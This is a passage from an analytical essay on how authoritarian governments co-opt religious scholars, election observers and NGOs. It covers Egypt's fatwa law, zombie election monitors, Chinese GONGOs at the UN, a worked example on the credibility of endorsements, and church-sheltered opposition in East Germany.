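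Anyone else who issues a fatwa risks up to six months in prison or a fine of 50,000 to 100,000 Egyptian pounds (about 1,000 to 2,000 dollars). The journalists' union asked parliament to drop the prison term, but parliament refused (Essam Eddin, 2025, *Parliament backs Al-Azhar's fatwa bill changes, rejects journalists' demands*).

In The Egyptian Gazette's *Egypt's new fatwa law*, a Dar al-Ifta official defended the law as a way to uphold professional standards, saying that untrained preachers and influencers had confused believers and sometimes incited violence. That is a real problem, but the law punishes learned scholars who lack authorization as readily as frauds. Al Manassa's *A quiet showdown over fatwa authority* (2025) judged that Al-Azhar had won against the ministry. Al-Azhar also gained a legal monopoly over scholars outside the state. On paper, the Egyptian law is stricter than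 the Saudi order of 2010 because it also regulates private fatwas.

| | Saudi Arabia | Egypt |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | The king names the Grand Mufti and all Council members, and can replace them at will | The president chose the Sheikh al-Azhar from 1961; since 2012 the Body of Senior Scholars elects him, and the president cannot dismiss him |
| Pay | State salaries and budgets, from a treasury rich in oil | State salaries and budgets, after the government took over the endowments in 1952 |
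| Fatwas | Public fatwas only from the Council and others with royal permission, since 2010 | Three bodies for public matters and a longer list for private ones, since 2025; prison or fines for others |
| Pulpits | The ministry employs preachers and can dismiss them for what they omit | Licensed preachers and set topics; a ministry text is optional since 2016; enforcement is patchy |
| Room to refuse | Very little: seven members lost their seats in 1992 for not signing | Some, on religious questions: Al-Azhar resisted the written sermon in 2016 and the president's divorce proposal in 2017 |

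## Sponsored election monitors and NGOs in international bodies

Nasser broadcast Al-Azhar's fatwas to win over Muslims in other Arab countries. Western governments and aid donors, by contrast, mainly want to know that a country's elections are fair and that its citizens can criticize their rulers. They get much of this information from election observers and NGOs, so some authoritarian governments have sponsored their own.

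### Real and imitation election missions

A serious election mission starts well before the vote, with observers following voter registration and the campaign. They visit many polling stations on election day and then watch the count. Some missions also check the official result with a parallel vote tabulation, in which observers record the results at a random sample of polling stations and statisticians use them to estimate the national result. If the official figures fall well outside the margin of error, somebody probably changed them after the local count. The method cannot detect ballot stuffing, so the mission also needs people watching the voting. The mission publishes its first findings soon after the election and a full report within weeks. Fifty-four organizations have signed a 2005 Declaration of Principles that sets out such standards.

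A low-quality monitor, or zombie monitor, is an observer group neither willing nor able to report fraud. It may send a few people who arrive for election day and visit few or no polling stations. It praises the election, sometimes before voting has ended, and seldom publishes a final report. To look credible, it may choose an official-sounding name, recruit well-known former politicians and copy wording from other observers' standards.

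Some low-quality monitors belong to regional organizations of states, while others are formally NGOs. CIS-EMO, founded in the Russian city of Nizhny Novgorod in 2002, issues reports almost identical to those of the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a Russian-led group of former Soviet republics. In 2018, people linked to the Russian government helped create another NGO, AFRIC, which has observed elections in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Mozambique and Zimbabwe.

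Ten organizations observed Azerbaijan's parliamentary election of 9 February 2020. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose 57 members include Azerbaijan, Russia and the United States, concluded in its 42-page final report that restrictive laws and the political environment had prevented genuine competition, despite the large number of candidates. The Commonwealth of Independent States, in a 10-page document, found the election "competitive, open, free" and democratic. GUAM, whose members are Georgia, Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Moldova, declared that the election had met international standards, including the OSCE's own.

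Anyone who compared the reports could see which observers had done more work. But most people never read such reports, and they would have learned from the news only that the observers disagreed.

### Which governments invite them

The political scientists Sarah Bush, Christina Cottiero and Lauren Prather collected data on 1,067 national elections between 2000 and 2020, leaving out long-established rich democracies, and identified 141 organizations that had sent observers. Low-quality monitors were present at about 23 percent of the elections in 2000 and 39 percent in 2020, while the number of elections with high-quality monitors stayed fairly stable.

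The researchers classed 107 of the 141 organizations as low-quality because they had not signed the 2005 declaration. This rule makes mistakes in both directions. The parliamentary forum of the Southern African Development Community signed, although its early assessments often pass over serious irregularities, while a group that observes a single election may never have heard of the declaration. The researchers therefore tried a second rule, which classed 113 organizations as low-quality because their final reports were mostly missing or shorter than three pages.

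Under both rules, countries with closer ties to Russia were more likely to host low-quality monitors. Other things being equal, a country that exported nothing to Russia had an estimated 42 percent chance of hosting at least one, compared with 60 percent for a country that sent Russia a quarter of its exports. Members of mostly autocratic regional organizations were also more likely to host them, though this link weakened once the researchers accounted for organizations that included Russia. The host country's level of democracy mattered less than they expected. Botswana, a democracy, often hosts low-quality monitors, while some dictatorships host none.

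Russia had a particular reason to promote these monitors. As an OSCE member, it had agreed to invite foreign observers, and critical OSCE reports had preceded the protests of the colour revolutions. Friendly observers gave it a way to counter such criticism. Other governments may invite them to please Russia or because they have seen their neighbours do so, but the data are not sufficient to distinguish these motives.

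### Whether friendly observers convince anyone

In an experiment in Tunisia after the 2014 elections, Bush and Prather told randomly chosen groups of people about different foreign observers. Hearing about observers from the Arab League, most of whose members are autocracies, raised confidence in the elections more than hearing about observers from the European Union or the United States. Tunisians considered the Arab League's observers fairly capable and unbiased. The experiment shows that a weak observer can add credibility, but because those elections were generally fair, it does not show that such an observer can hide fraud.

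Özkaraca and Pratt (2026), in *Blaming the Refs*, tested whether praise from a zombie monitor can restore confidence in an election that a credible mission has already criticized. They described a fictional disputed presidential election in Kenya to about 1,000 Kenyan citizens. The critical report lowered the citizens' trust in the election, and the zombie monitor's praise did not restore it. Özkaraca and Pratt then ran a policy simulation on the same election with about 200 current and former American foreign policy officials. The praise partly restored the officials' confidence in the election and made them less inclined to punish the government, for example by suspending aid.

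Surprisingly, the professionals were easier to sway than the public. Özkaraca and Pratt point out that citizens know their own politics and have firm loyalties, while foreign officials judge from a distance. A government that depends on aid may therefore gain more from zombie monitors abroad than at home.

Friendly observers may also help a government at home just by creating doubt about whether an election was unfair. Morrison and colleagues (2024) found that protest after an election is less likely when observers disagree about it than when they all criticize it. The disagreement may not be the cause, since governments that are good at preventing protest may also be good at attracting friendly observers.

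### How an NGO gains a voice at the United Nations

Consultative status with the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), one of the UN's main organs, is the UN equivalent of an election observer's invitation. It gives an NGO passes to UN buildings and allows it to submit written statements, hold events and speak at certain meetings, including those of the Human Rights Council in Geneva. An NGO goes through four stages to obtain this status.

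1. The NGO submits its charter, registration and accounts, and declares any government money and any officials among its leaders. It must have existed for at least two years, have a democratically adopted constitution and be accountable to its members.
2. UN staff check the application.
3. The Committee on NGOs, made up of 19 member states, considers it at one of two sessions a year. If any member asks a question, the committee usually postpones the application to the next session.
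4. The committee sends its recommendation to ECOSOC, which can overrule it.

The third stage lets a single government delay an applicant for years without voting against it. For *China at the UN* (2021), the political scientist Rana Siu Inboden reviewed the committee's records for 2016 to 2019 and found that China had asked the most questions, 340, followed by South Africa with 337. China questioned Peace Brigades International, which works with human rights defenders, at all seven sessions that discussed it in those years. It asked about the group's projects in Nepal, its choice of volunteers, its definition of "peaceful social change" and how it stayed independent while accepting government money. The group received consultative status in 2020.

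Viana David (2025) continued the count in *China's Efforts to Block Civil Society Access to the United Nations*, written for the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a Geneva NGO that trains activists to use the UN. Between 2020 and 2024 China asked 747 questions and caused 19 percent of all postponements. Groups far from human rights work were also affected. For example, China held up a psychoanalysts' association in Madrid because articles on its website used a term for Taiwan that China objected to.

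ECOSOC sometimes overrules the committee. It accredited the International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, after the committee had delayed its application for more than 15 years. But a government, usually the United States, has to force a vote each time.

The United States and Britain use the same tactic against Chinese applicants. According to Viana David, the United States questioned them 78 times between 2020 and 2024, and Britain asked groups linked to ministries how they could remain non-governmental. Unlike questions about Taiwan, which the eligibility rules do not mention, Britain's question bears directly on those rules. Still, China can correctly reply that both sides use questions to keep out groups they distrust.

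China has also helped friendly groups apply for consultative status at the UN. In 2020 its foreign ministry said it had "vigorously supported and guided" domestic NGOs to go abroad through the UN, and since 2021 local governments have run seminars and online tutorials on how to get the status. By April 2025 the UN had accredited 106 NGOs that it lists under China, half of them since 2018.

### Counting China's GONGOs

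The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists examined all 106, which include groups from Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. It concluded in 2025 that 59 were closely tied to the Chinese state or the Party. Officials held leading posts in 46, and ten received more than half their money from the state.

ICIJ's *Inside China Targets* explains that an organization counted as a GONGO if most of its money came from the government, a current official helped to lead it, or it made pro-China statements at the UN. Twenty-eight of the 59 met at least two of these criteria.

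The third criterion is weak, because an independent group might sincerely agree with its government. But between three and 13 of the 59 organizations qualified on their statements alone, and the finding holds without them. The first two criteria would cover 56 organizations if no group met both, and 46 if every state-funded group also had an official among its leaders.

Viana David counts much more broadly, classing nearly all 106 as apparent GONGOs. His indicators include leaders who are former officials and charters that provide for Party cells, which many registered groups in China must accept regardless of their work.

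The other major count concerns the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states regularly examine each country's human rights record. Any NGO may submit a report beforehand. *UPR Stakeholders' Submissions Flooded with PRC-Sympathetic Reports*, by the Congressional-Executive Commission on China (CECC), covers China's review of January 2024. CECC is a US government body, made up mainly of members of Congress, that monitors human rights in China, so it is not a neutral judge. But it listed every organization it counted and linked to many of the charters, so others can check its work.

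CECC's staff classed 80 of the 162 submissions as "PRC-sympathetic", meaning that they repeated the claims of China's national report or left out important facts about abuses that appeared in other submissions, UN documents or governments' questions. Of the 80, 41 came from mainland groups, 23 from groups in Hong Kong and Macau, and 16 from Cuba, Egypt, Iran, Russia and Venezuela.

The rule on omissions could count a group as sympathetic because it wrote only about its own specialty. For example, an association for blind people might qualify if it described access to schools and did not mention Xinjiang. CECC states that the term does not imply any particular relationship with the Chinese government. The label is based on what a group wrote, so it cannot show who controls the group.

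CECC's staff looked for evidence of Party control in the charters of the 41 mainland organizations. They found 27 charters online, 24 of which required loyalty to the Party. The United Nations Association of China included this requirement in its Chinese charter but not in the English translation. A charter without the requirement does not necessarily mean the organization is independent of the Party. Of the three charters that lacked it, two belong to federations for acupuncture and Chinese medicine and the third to an association for Tibetan culture. In 2014 an activist reported that someone affiliated with the Tibetan association had photographed her and her laptop screen at the UN.

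Viana David attributes 36 percent of the same 162 submissions, or about 58, to Chinese GONGOs or apparent GONGOs. This is close to CECC's count of 64 sympathetic submissions from China, Hong Kong and Macau, although CECC classified the texts and Viana David classified the organizations.

### Ten speaking slots

A few months after each review, the Human Rights Council formally adopts the outcome and gives NGOs ten speaking slots. If the council drew the speakers at random from the NGOs behind the 162 submissions, with one entry per submission, the 82 submissions that CECC did not class as sympathetic would make up 51 percent of the entries and get about five slots on average. The table shows how that average would change with the number of sympathetic submissions.

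| Sympathetic submissions | All submissions | Expected slots for the 82 others |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 10 |
| 20 | 102 | 8.0 |
| 40 | 122 | 6.7 |
| 80 | 162 | 5.1 |
| 160 | 242 | 3.4 |

The first 20 sympathetic submissions would take two slots from the others, while the next 60 would take only three more. Flooding a list therefore works best at the start, and a government can take a large share of its critics' time without outnumbering them.

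Chinese GONGOs took five of the ten slots in June 2024, according to both ICIJ and Viana David. *China deploys army of fake NGOs at UN to intimidate critics*, an AFP report, says that more than half went to "pro-government groups", which may include friendly groups from other countries. The figure of five matches the calculation partly by chance. Only accredited NGOs may speak, and just 32 of the 80 sympathetic groups had consultative status. In March 2019, Chinese GONGOs won six slots with only 16 groups registered to speak, compared with 26 in 2024.

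Outside China's own review, the loss is much smaller. Chinese GONGOs delivered 82 statements at the council in 2024, up from five in 2018, but that was only about one in 25 NGO statements.

GONGO representatives also filled most of the NGO seats on the day of the 2024 review, so most of the activists working on China could not get in, even after queueing for over an hour. Several people reported that GONGO representatives had photographed them. Two months later, four people who said they were from a "Guangdong Human Rights Association" came to ISHR's office shortly before a confidential meeting between activists and the UN's human rights chief. ISHR identified one of them as a Party secretary at a university institute who had just spoken at the council for a Chinese GONGO.

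In September 2013, Chinese authorities detained Cao Shunli at Beijing airport as she left for human rights training in Geneva. She died in custody six months later. The UN human rights office says participation by Chinese human rights defenders has since fallen to a record low. Fear probably contributed more to this decline than speaking time lost to government-organized NGOs, though these groups add to the fear by watching who attends.

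Diplomats who spoke anonymously to ISHR doubted that the groups persuade anyone. One from a developing country said they were easy to recognize because they call everything perfect, while real civil society usually criticizes. But few diplomats would admit to being fooled, and the American officials in the Kenyan simulation were also experienced.

### Open doors at the OSCE

The OSCE has no equivalent of the UN's NGO committee, and both independent and sponsored groups can usually attend its human rights meetings and speak directly to governments. *Non-Governmental Participation in the OSCE* (2017), by the Commission on Security and Cooperation in Europe, a US government body, noted a recent increase in government-organized NGOs (GONGOs) at these meetings. *Unmasking GONGOS as Agents of Illiberalism* (Peyrouse, 2024) describes how GONGOs spread false information, answer criticism by pointing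 to Western faults, and dismiss independent activists as tools of foreign interference.

In *SHDM 2 SESSION 2*, a statement to one such meeting, the Human Rights House Foundation complained of GONGOs from Russia and Azerbaijan. It asked governments to set up a working group but warned them not to restrict real NGOs by accident.

The UN human rights office told ICIJ that separating "authentic" NGOs from others would be unworkable and open to abuse. The UN's experience justifies that warning, since its NGO committee was supposed to admit suitable groups and became a way to exclude critics. CECC suggests that the committee consider how freely NGOs can operate in an applicant's home country. But the committee's member states would apply the test, and by ICIJ's count half of them over the past decade have been authoritarian. Publishing each group's funders and its leaders' official posts would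 be safer, because it would inform listeners without giving any government a new veto.

### Whether Western-funded NGOs are any different

Governments accused of sponsoring GONGOs reply that Western-funded NGOs also serve their donors. Russia defends its foreign-agent law in similar terms. In February 2024, twelve states from a group that includes China, Russia and Cuba argued in a UN working paper that well-funded NGOs follow their donors' geopolitical interests, and questioned whose interests non-Western NGOs serve when rich countries fund them. The Dominican Republic replied on behalf of 58 states and the European Union, rejecting the idea that NGOs are instruments of rich countries and large corporations.

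The twelve states have a point about NGOs' dependence on donors. ICIJ reports that American aid cuts in 2025 left many groups that work on China in difficulty, so they had evidently relied on American money. Donors can also influence which abuses NGOs study by choosing what to fund.

The accusation is wrong if it means that Chinese and Western-funded NGOs are equally controlled. ICIJ reviewed hundreds of statements that Chinese NGOs made at the council between 2018 and 2024 and found none that criticized China. Western-funded NGOs regularly criticize Western governments there. The ISHR study that accuses China also names the United States among the powers that might restrict civil society at the UN. A fairer comparison would count how often each NGO criticizes the government that funds it, but ICIJ and ISHR counted only Chinese groups.

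## How official clergy and sponsored groups lose credibility

An endorsement persuades people only if they think the speaker could have withheld it, so a group that never criticizes its government is a weak advocate for it. Rulers who pay scholars, election observers or charities to support them therefore face a trade-off, because more reliable support is less convincing.

### A worked example: what a fatwa is worth

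In this hypothetical example, a listener thinks a new policy is 50 percent likely to be good. A free scholar endorses good policies 90 percent of the time and bad ones 20 percent of the time. Out of 100 policies, he endorses 45 of the 50 good ones and 10 of the 50 bad ones. Since 45 of his 55 endorsements are right, hearing one raises the listener's estimate to 82 percent.

Suppose the listener thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the scholar must endorse whatever the ruler proposes. The listener then expects the scholar to endorse 49 of the good policies and 42 of the bad ones, so an endorsement raises the listener's belief that a policy is good to only 54 percent.

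| Chance that the scholar must endorse | How often he endorses | Belief after an endorsement | Belief after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55% | 82% | 11% |
| 20% | 64% | 72% | 11% |
| 50% | 78% | 61% | 11% |
| 80% | 91% | 54% | 11% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | He never refuses |

A scholar's refusal counts just as much however tightly the state controls the clergy, because only a scholar who was free to refuse could have done so. This may be why King Fahd cared so much about seven missing signatures in 1992.

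Partial control can serve a ruler better than full control. If people go along with a policy only when they are at least 60 percent sure it is good, a free scholar persuades them 55 percent of the time. A scholar whom they think has a 50 percent chance of being under orders persuades them 78 percent of the time, but if they put that chance at 80 percent, he never does. A sheikh who occasionally defies the president, as Ahmed al-Tayeb did over verbal divorce, may therefore be more useful to him on other matters than one who never does. The example assumes that listeners judge the scholar's freedom correctly and care only about the merits of the policy, though some people obey out of fear or respect for the office.

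### What a ruler must pay

In *Religious Co-option in Autocracy*, the economists Auriol and Platteau (2016) modelled the cost of buying clerics' support. Their ruler wants reforms that will enrich him, such as secular courts, but clerics dislike these reforms to different degrees, so he offers to pay for their support. Clerics who accept are paid only if he stays in power, but the damage to their reputation lasts either way.

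A cleric accepts a payment *w* if *pw* ≥ *θV*, where *p* is the chance that the ruler survives, *V* is the strictest cleric's loss from the reforms, and *θ* measures how strict this cleric is, from 0 to 1. The chance of survival equals the share of clerics who accept, so each cleric has to guess what the others will do. If all of them expect the rest to refuse, nobody accepts.

In a decentralized religion such as Sunni Islam, the ruler does not know which clerics object most to the reforms, so he offers them all the same amount, enough to win over the strictest cleric he wants. The leaders of a centralized church know their own priests and can give each one only what he needs. Suppose the ruler is sure to survive and the support of five clerics costs 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. If he deals with them separately, he must pay each one 50, or 250 in total. Through a church, he can win over all five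 for 150, plus whatever its head gains by bargaining.

Auriol and Platteau conclude that autocracies are less stable when the clergy is decentralized, and that a ruler who wants every cleric's support must then settle for fewer reforms. He can instead reform anyway and leave the strictest clerics in opposition. In their account, Atatürk did this in Turkey in the 1920s when he made imams civil servants and banned the Sufi orders, and popular Islam later became a vehicle for opposition.

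They use their historical cases to illustrate the model, not to test it, and they leave out repression. One study they cite found that rulers in Christian western Europe kept power longer than Muslim rulers between 800 and 1600, but attributed this to differences between their armies. In their Saudi case, they say that the Wahhabi clergy always supported the monarchy. This is broadly true of the official scholars, but the country's most serious religious opposition of the 1990s came from outside their ranks.

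In the model, a bought cleric is also as useful to the ruler as a willing one. Credibility comes up only in a remark that a ruler should not choose a church leader from his inner circle, because such a leader would have less power to legitimize him. But the strictest clerics are the most expensive to buy, and their support would impress people most because it is unexpected. Once people learn that the ruler paid for it, that support loses much of its value.

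### The Sahwa preachers

The Saudi opposition grew after the Council of Senior Scholars approved the arrival of American troops in August 1990. Saad al-Faqih, an exiled dissident, told Fanack, a Middle East news site, that the leaders of the Sahwa were shocked by the king's decision to admit the Americans and the official clergy's fatwa supporting it, but not by Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. The two best-known Sahwa preachers, Salman al-Awda and Safar al-Hawali, taught at state universities, so they too drew government salaries. Unlike the official scholars, they opposed the king in public, and their sermons circulated on cassette.

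After demonstrations in the town of Burayda in September 1994, the government arrested both men, along with nearly 1,300 of their supporters, and held the two for almost five years. The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington research organization, judges that prison gave the preachers more popular legitimacy than the official scholars had. This is an observer's impression, since there were no reliable polls on the question. In a more systematic study of Saudi Twitter, published in 2020, Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel found that clerics and activists usually stopped criticizing the government after being imprisoned, while their followers criticized the ruling family more.

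Crown Prince Abdullah released the leading preachers in June 1999 and could then use their reputation. After militants linked to al-Qaeda bombed housing compounds in Riyadh in 2003, the government needed scholars whom potential recruits might respect. Official scholars could condemn the violence, but none of them had gone to prison for defying the king, as the released preachers had. Al-Awda condemned the violence, and in 2007 he reproached Osama bin Laden on television. Ayidh al-Qarni, another Sahwa preacher who had been in prison, interviewed jailed radical scholars on state television as they recanted.

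The preachers lost some of their audience by moving closer to the government. Around 2000, harder-line scholars such as Hamud al-Shuaybi attracted young militants who thought the Sahwa's leaders had become too moderate. But al-Awda still had millions of followers when police arrested him again in 2017. He could still disagree with the government, and had supported the Arab uprisings of 2011 and called for the release of political prisoners.

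In May 2019 Ayidh al-Qarni apologized on television for the Sahwa's severity and praised the crown prince's moderate Islam. He may have been sincere, but prosecutors were seeking the death penalty for al-Awda and for Awad al-Qarni, a different preacher, so viewers had little reason to believe Ayidh was free to say anything else.

### Egypt's cassette and satellite preachers

Egyptians also had reason to doubt official rulings. Al-Azhar reversed its own 1962 fatwa when it endorsed Sadat's peace treaty with Israel, citing treaties that the Prophet Muhammad had made. Auriol and Platteau also describe a 2007 ruling by the grand mufti that a driver is not to blame for killing someone who deliberately stands in the way. He issued it days after a minibus under police control killed a woman who was trying to stop her sister-in-law's arrest.

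Abd al-Hamid Kishk, a blind preacher trained at Al-Azhar, was the best-known alternative to the official clergy in the 1970s. He attacked corruption and mocked official scholars in a Cairo mosque that drew thousands every Friday, and cassettes of his sermons sold across the Arab world. Sadat had him arrested with more than 1,500 other critics in September 1981. Mubarak's government freed him the next year but kept him out of the pulpit, though by then anyone with two tape recorders could copy his sermons.

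The anthropologist Charles Hirschkind, who studied people listening to cassette sermons in Cairo in the 1990s, warned against seeing the tapes mainly as political protest. In *The Ethical Soundscape* (2006), he describes people who played them at work or in taxis to become more pious. The tapes' popularity is therefore weak evidence that listeners distrusted Al-Azhar.

Satellite television brought in preachers with no religious training. Amr Khaled, an accountant who wore a suit and spoke in everyday Egyptian Arabic, became a star in the early 2000s. Salafi preachers, who call for a return to the practice of the earliest Muslims, soon had their own channels. The authorities shut several in 2010 and again on the night the army removed President Morsi in 2013. Khaled's independence from the state did not protect his reputation. In 2018 he apologized after widespread ridicule of an advertisement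 in which he suggested that a brand of chicken would improve viewers' worship during Ramadan.

### Blocked careers and jihadist preaching

A state that controls religious careers has a limited number of official posts, so some trained men are left without one. In *Deadly Clerics* (2017), Richard Nielsen proposes what he half-jokingly calls "a disgruntled-graduate-student theory of jihad," arguing that some of these men turn to preaching jihad because their academic ambitions failed.

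Nielsen listed 11,000 Arabic-speaking clerics with a presence online and sampled 200 of them. He gathered their biographies and statistically analyzed their writings to score how far each supported jihad. He also did research among student clerics in Cairo over two years, according to MIT News' *Why some Muslim clerics become jihadists*. Clerics with strong academic networks were more likely to get academic posts and much less likely to become jihadists. Those with jobs in state-run religious, academic or political institutions were extremely unlikely to preach violence.

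The most obvious objection is that employers may reject men who are already radical. Nielsen accepts that his evidence is circumstantial and notes that a cleric on the state's payroll may support jihad in private. The finding therefore shows that state jobs are correlated with public restraint, but not how much of this restraint the jobs cause.

Exclusion can also help a preacher. Auriol and Platteau cite earlier work by Nielsen suggesting that clerics without good connections can prove their independence by openly supporting jihad. Because this is dangerous, audiences have reason to think they are sincere. Yet jihadist clerics also claim academic credentials. Anwar al-Awlaki, an American-born preacher for al-Qaeda, advertised a master's degree that he seems never to have finished. Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, publicized his doctorate from the University of Baghdad.

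### Whether people distrust official scholars

Surveys have measured trust in religious leaders in general more often than they have compared trust in official and unofficial scholars. The Arab Barometer, a regular survey of Arab countries, found that the share of people with at least moderate trust in their religious leaders fell from about half in 2013 to about 40 percent in 2018. Trust in Islamist parties also fell, so people who stop trusting official clergy do not necessarily turn to their critics.

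Few experiments have tested the credibility argument directly by showing people the same fatwa and randomly varying whether its author is a state employee. The closest evidence from another field is less favourable to the argument, since Tunisians gave more weight to observers from the Arab League than to Western ones.

Egypt provides the best evidence that clergy can keep the public's trust despite ties to the state. Muhammad Mitwalli al-Sha'rawi served as Sadat's minister of endowments and explained the Qur'an on state television for years, and he was probably the country's most popular preacher until his death in 1998. He also spoke frankly to Mubarak, reminding him in public in 1995 that God gives power to whom he wishes. After Mubarak fell, Islamists dominated the assembly that wrote the 2012 constitution, which required consultation with Al-Azhar's senior scholars on matters of Islamic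 law. The Islamists had good reason to resent Al-Azhar for serving Mubarak, but they still valued its authority.

People may trust Al-Azhar on prayer or inheritance but ignore it on elections, where they know the government has a stake. That would fit the worked example, because officials rarely care how a scholar answers a question about fasting. Answers to a general question about trust would then be weak evidence of whether a political fatwa persuades anyone.

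Endorsements that nobody believes can still be useful to a ruler. Haifeng Huang (2015) surveyed students at a Chinese university and found that those who had received more political education were no more satisfied with the government. But they thought it was better able to keep order and were less willing to take part in dissent. A council of religious scholars that approves everything may similarly remind people how thoroughly the state controls religion.

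### The Guo Meimei scandal

The Red Cross Society of China's loss of public trust is well documented and did not involve a political dispute. *Social Media Keep Buzzing!* (Yang Cheng, 2016) describes the Society as state-run in practice, funded mainly by subsidies and staffed by people who resemble government officials. In June 2011 a 20-year-old woman calling herself Guo Meimei posted pictures of her sports car and luxury handbags on the social media site Weibo and claimed to be the Society's "business general manager". Many readers concluded that she was living on donations.

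The Red Cross denied any connection with Guo Meimei, threatened legal action over the rumours and then promised to publish its accounts. An official inquiry found no link between Guo and the Red Cross but did find serious flaws in the charity's management, according to Shanghai Daily's *Earthquake reveals shift in charity sector*. Many people still did not believe there was no link, since such a finding is convincing only if the investigators were free to conclude otherwise. The Conversation's *Chinese internet celebrity's fall from grace is designed to distract* reports that Guo had a relationship with a commercial organizer at the Red Cross, who had to give up his position.

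| Year | Donations to the Red Cross | Share of all donations in China |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 7.1 billion yuan | 6.5% |
| 2011 | 2.9 billion | 3.4% |
| 2012 | About 2.2 billion | 2.7% |
| 2013 | 3.2 billion | Not available |
| 2014 | 2.6 billion | 2.5% |

The amounts for 2010 and 2012 are calculated from reported percentage changes. The 2011 drop was partly due to a fall in disaster giving. An earthquake in Qinghai province had brought in large gifts in 2010, and disaster donations across the country fell by 20 billion yuan the next year, according to Shanghai Daily's *Red Cross donations decline*. But the Society's share was still low in 2014, at 2.5 percent, according to China Daily's *Red Cross still in the woods* (2015).

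Other state bodies received much of the money. Zhuang (2023) found in *The Architecture of Grassroots-Oriented Corporate Philanthropy in China* that their share of donations rose from 53 percent in 2010 to 73 percent in 2012. He describes these as corporate gifts, though his 2011 figure for the Red Cross equals its official share of all donations. Shanghai Daily's *Donations dive after charity scandal* reported that donations to charities fell by about 5.4 billion yuan between the spring and summer of 2011, while direct gifts to people in need rose by only 88 million. A ministry official said total giving had stayed flat, which implies that most of the difference went to the government itself. Companies often give to state bodies to please officials, so their donations are a poor measure of trust.

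Individual donors moved further from the state. On the day of the April 2013 earthquake in Sichuan, the One Foundation, a private charity started by the film star Jet Li, raised over 10 million yuan, while the Red Cross raised 140,000 yuan. The gap narrowed within days, when the Red Cross had received more than 10 million dollars and the independent platform Sina Microcharities more than 13 million, according to the magazine Nonprofit Quarterly. The Red Cross had also delivered 500 tents eight hours after the earthquake, which private charities would have struggled to do.

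China's government can direct donations to an organization that donors distrust. During the first coronavirus outbreak in 2020, it ordered donations for Hubei province to go through five state-backed charities, according to the South China Morning Post's *China Red Cross under fire over poor distribution of masks, medical supplies*. The Hubei Red Cross apologized for its handling of medical supplies. Many private donors chose the singer Han Hong's foundation, which stopped taking gifts on 31 January because it could not process any more. By then it had raised over 140 million yuan, according to China Development Brief, a publication on Chinese civil society.

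### Hidden sponsorship

A sponsor can avoid this loss of credibility by hiding its control. If listeners believe a controlled scholar is independent, his endorsement raises their belief to 82 percent, just as an independent scholar's would. When they learn the truth, they have reason to discount his past statements as well as his future ones.

The Central Intelligence Agency secretly helped fund *Encounter*, a London literary and political magazine founded in 1953, through an international association of anti-communist intellectuals. Many of its writers would have refused to work for an intelligence service, and their independence made the magazine persuasive. After the funding became public, the poet Stephen Spender and the critic Frank Kermode resigned as editors in 1967, saying they had been misled, but the magazine continued for more than twenty years afterward.

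Exposure did even less damage to the Russian Orthodox Church. After researchers matched KGB code names to its leading bishops in 1992, Russian surveys still ranked it among the country's most trusted institutions. Believers had deserted the Soviet-backed Renovationist church in the 1920s because Patriarch Tikhon offered them the same sacraments without ties to the secret police. But in the 1990s, most Russians who wanted an Orthodox baptism or funeral had no comparable alternative.

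## Licensed churches that sheltered opposition in East Germany and Poland

In the 1980s, the communist governments of East Germany and Poland permitted churches that lent their rooms to the opposition. Protestant churches in East Germany lent rooms to a few thousand activists, and the Catholic Church in Poland lent them to a banned trade union with millions of supporters. The Soviet government also tolerated the Orthodox Church, but it had much more say in who led that church than the East German and Polish governments had in who led the churches in their countries.

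### What permission was worth

East Germans had to register any "large" gathering in advance, and officials applied the rule even to regular meetings of half a dozen people. Sabrina Ramet, who interviewed clergy and officials there in 1988, writes in *Protestantism in East Germany, 1949-1989* that church events were the only exception. A peace group therefore had a reason to meet in a parish hall even if its members did not believe in God.

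Churches could also print bulletins without permission if they marked them for internal church use, and activists learned to put that label on their own magazines. State presses printed the five regional Protestant newspapers, however, so officials could check each issue before it appeared. The main Protestant church also had more than 4,000 active clergy and ran 44 hospitals and 278 kindergartens and day nurseries. Pastor Curt Stauss, who worked with young people near Halle, told East-West Report that the church had two treasures to offer the punks who came to it, large premises and employees with big hearts.

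Much of the money came from abroad. West German churches subsidized their eastern partners, and the East German state also profited because the subsidies arrived in hard currency. Clergy could travel to the West when most citizens could not.

### The "church in socialism"

Until 1969 most East German Protestants belonged to the same church organization as West German ones. The ruling Socialist Unity Party (SED) pressed them to separate, and that year they formed their own federation. In 1971 its chairman, Bishop Albrecht Schönherr, said that it wanted to be a church neither alongside socialism nor against it, but in it. The phrase was ambiguous, which suited both the church and the SED. German History in Documents and Images' *The Protestant Compromise with the East German State*, which reproduces a 1977 church report, notes that it could be a simple statement of location or an endorsement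 of the regime.

On 6 March 1978 Schönherr met the Party leader, Erich Honecker. The Church received broadcasting time, pensions for its older clergy and permission to build churches in new towns. Paul Oestreicher, in *Church and State in East Germany*, put the number of new churches at about 50 and said West German Protestants would largely pay for them. He reported that some believers feared a state church like Romania's, but he thought this unlikely because the Church's leaders were too independent.

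Honecker wanted calmer relations with the Church before he introduced military instruction in schools that September, but its leaders warned that the lessons would teach children to hate and proposed "peace education" instead. In 1980 young Protestants organized the first Peace Decade, ten days of discussions on disarmament and the environment, and small peace groups soon formed in the larger cities. Ramet estimates that perhaps 95 percent of the groups had links to a church, although between 30 and 50 percent of their members were not Christians.

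In June 1989 the Stasi, the secret police, counted 160 opposition groups with about 2,500 members, according to German History in Documents and Images. It could have arrested many of them. But it needed Honecker's permission, and he hesitated because he feared losing standing in the West, according to the online archive Stasi-Mediathek.

### The raid on the Environmental Library

In September 1986 activists opened an Environmental Library in the basement of East Berlin's Zion Church, in rooms Pastor Hans Simon gave them. It lent Western books and printed a magazine, *Umweltblätter*, under the Church's protection. The Stasi suspected the library of also printing *Grenzfall*, a human rights paper that the Church's permission did not cover.

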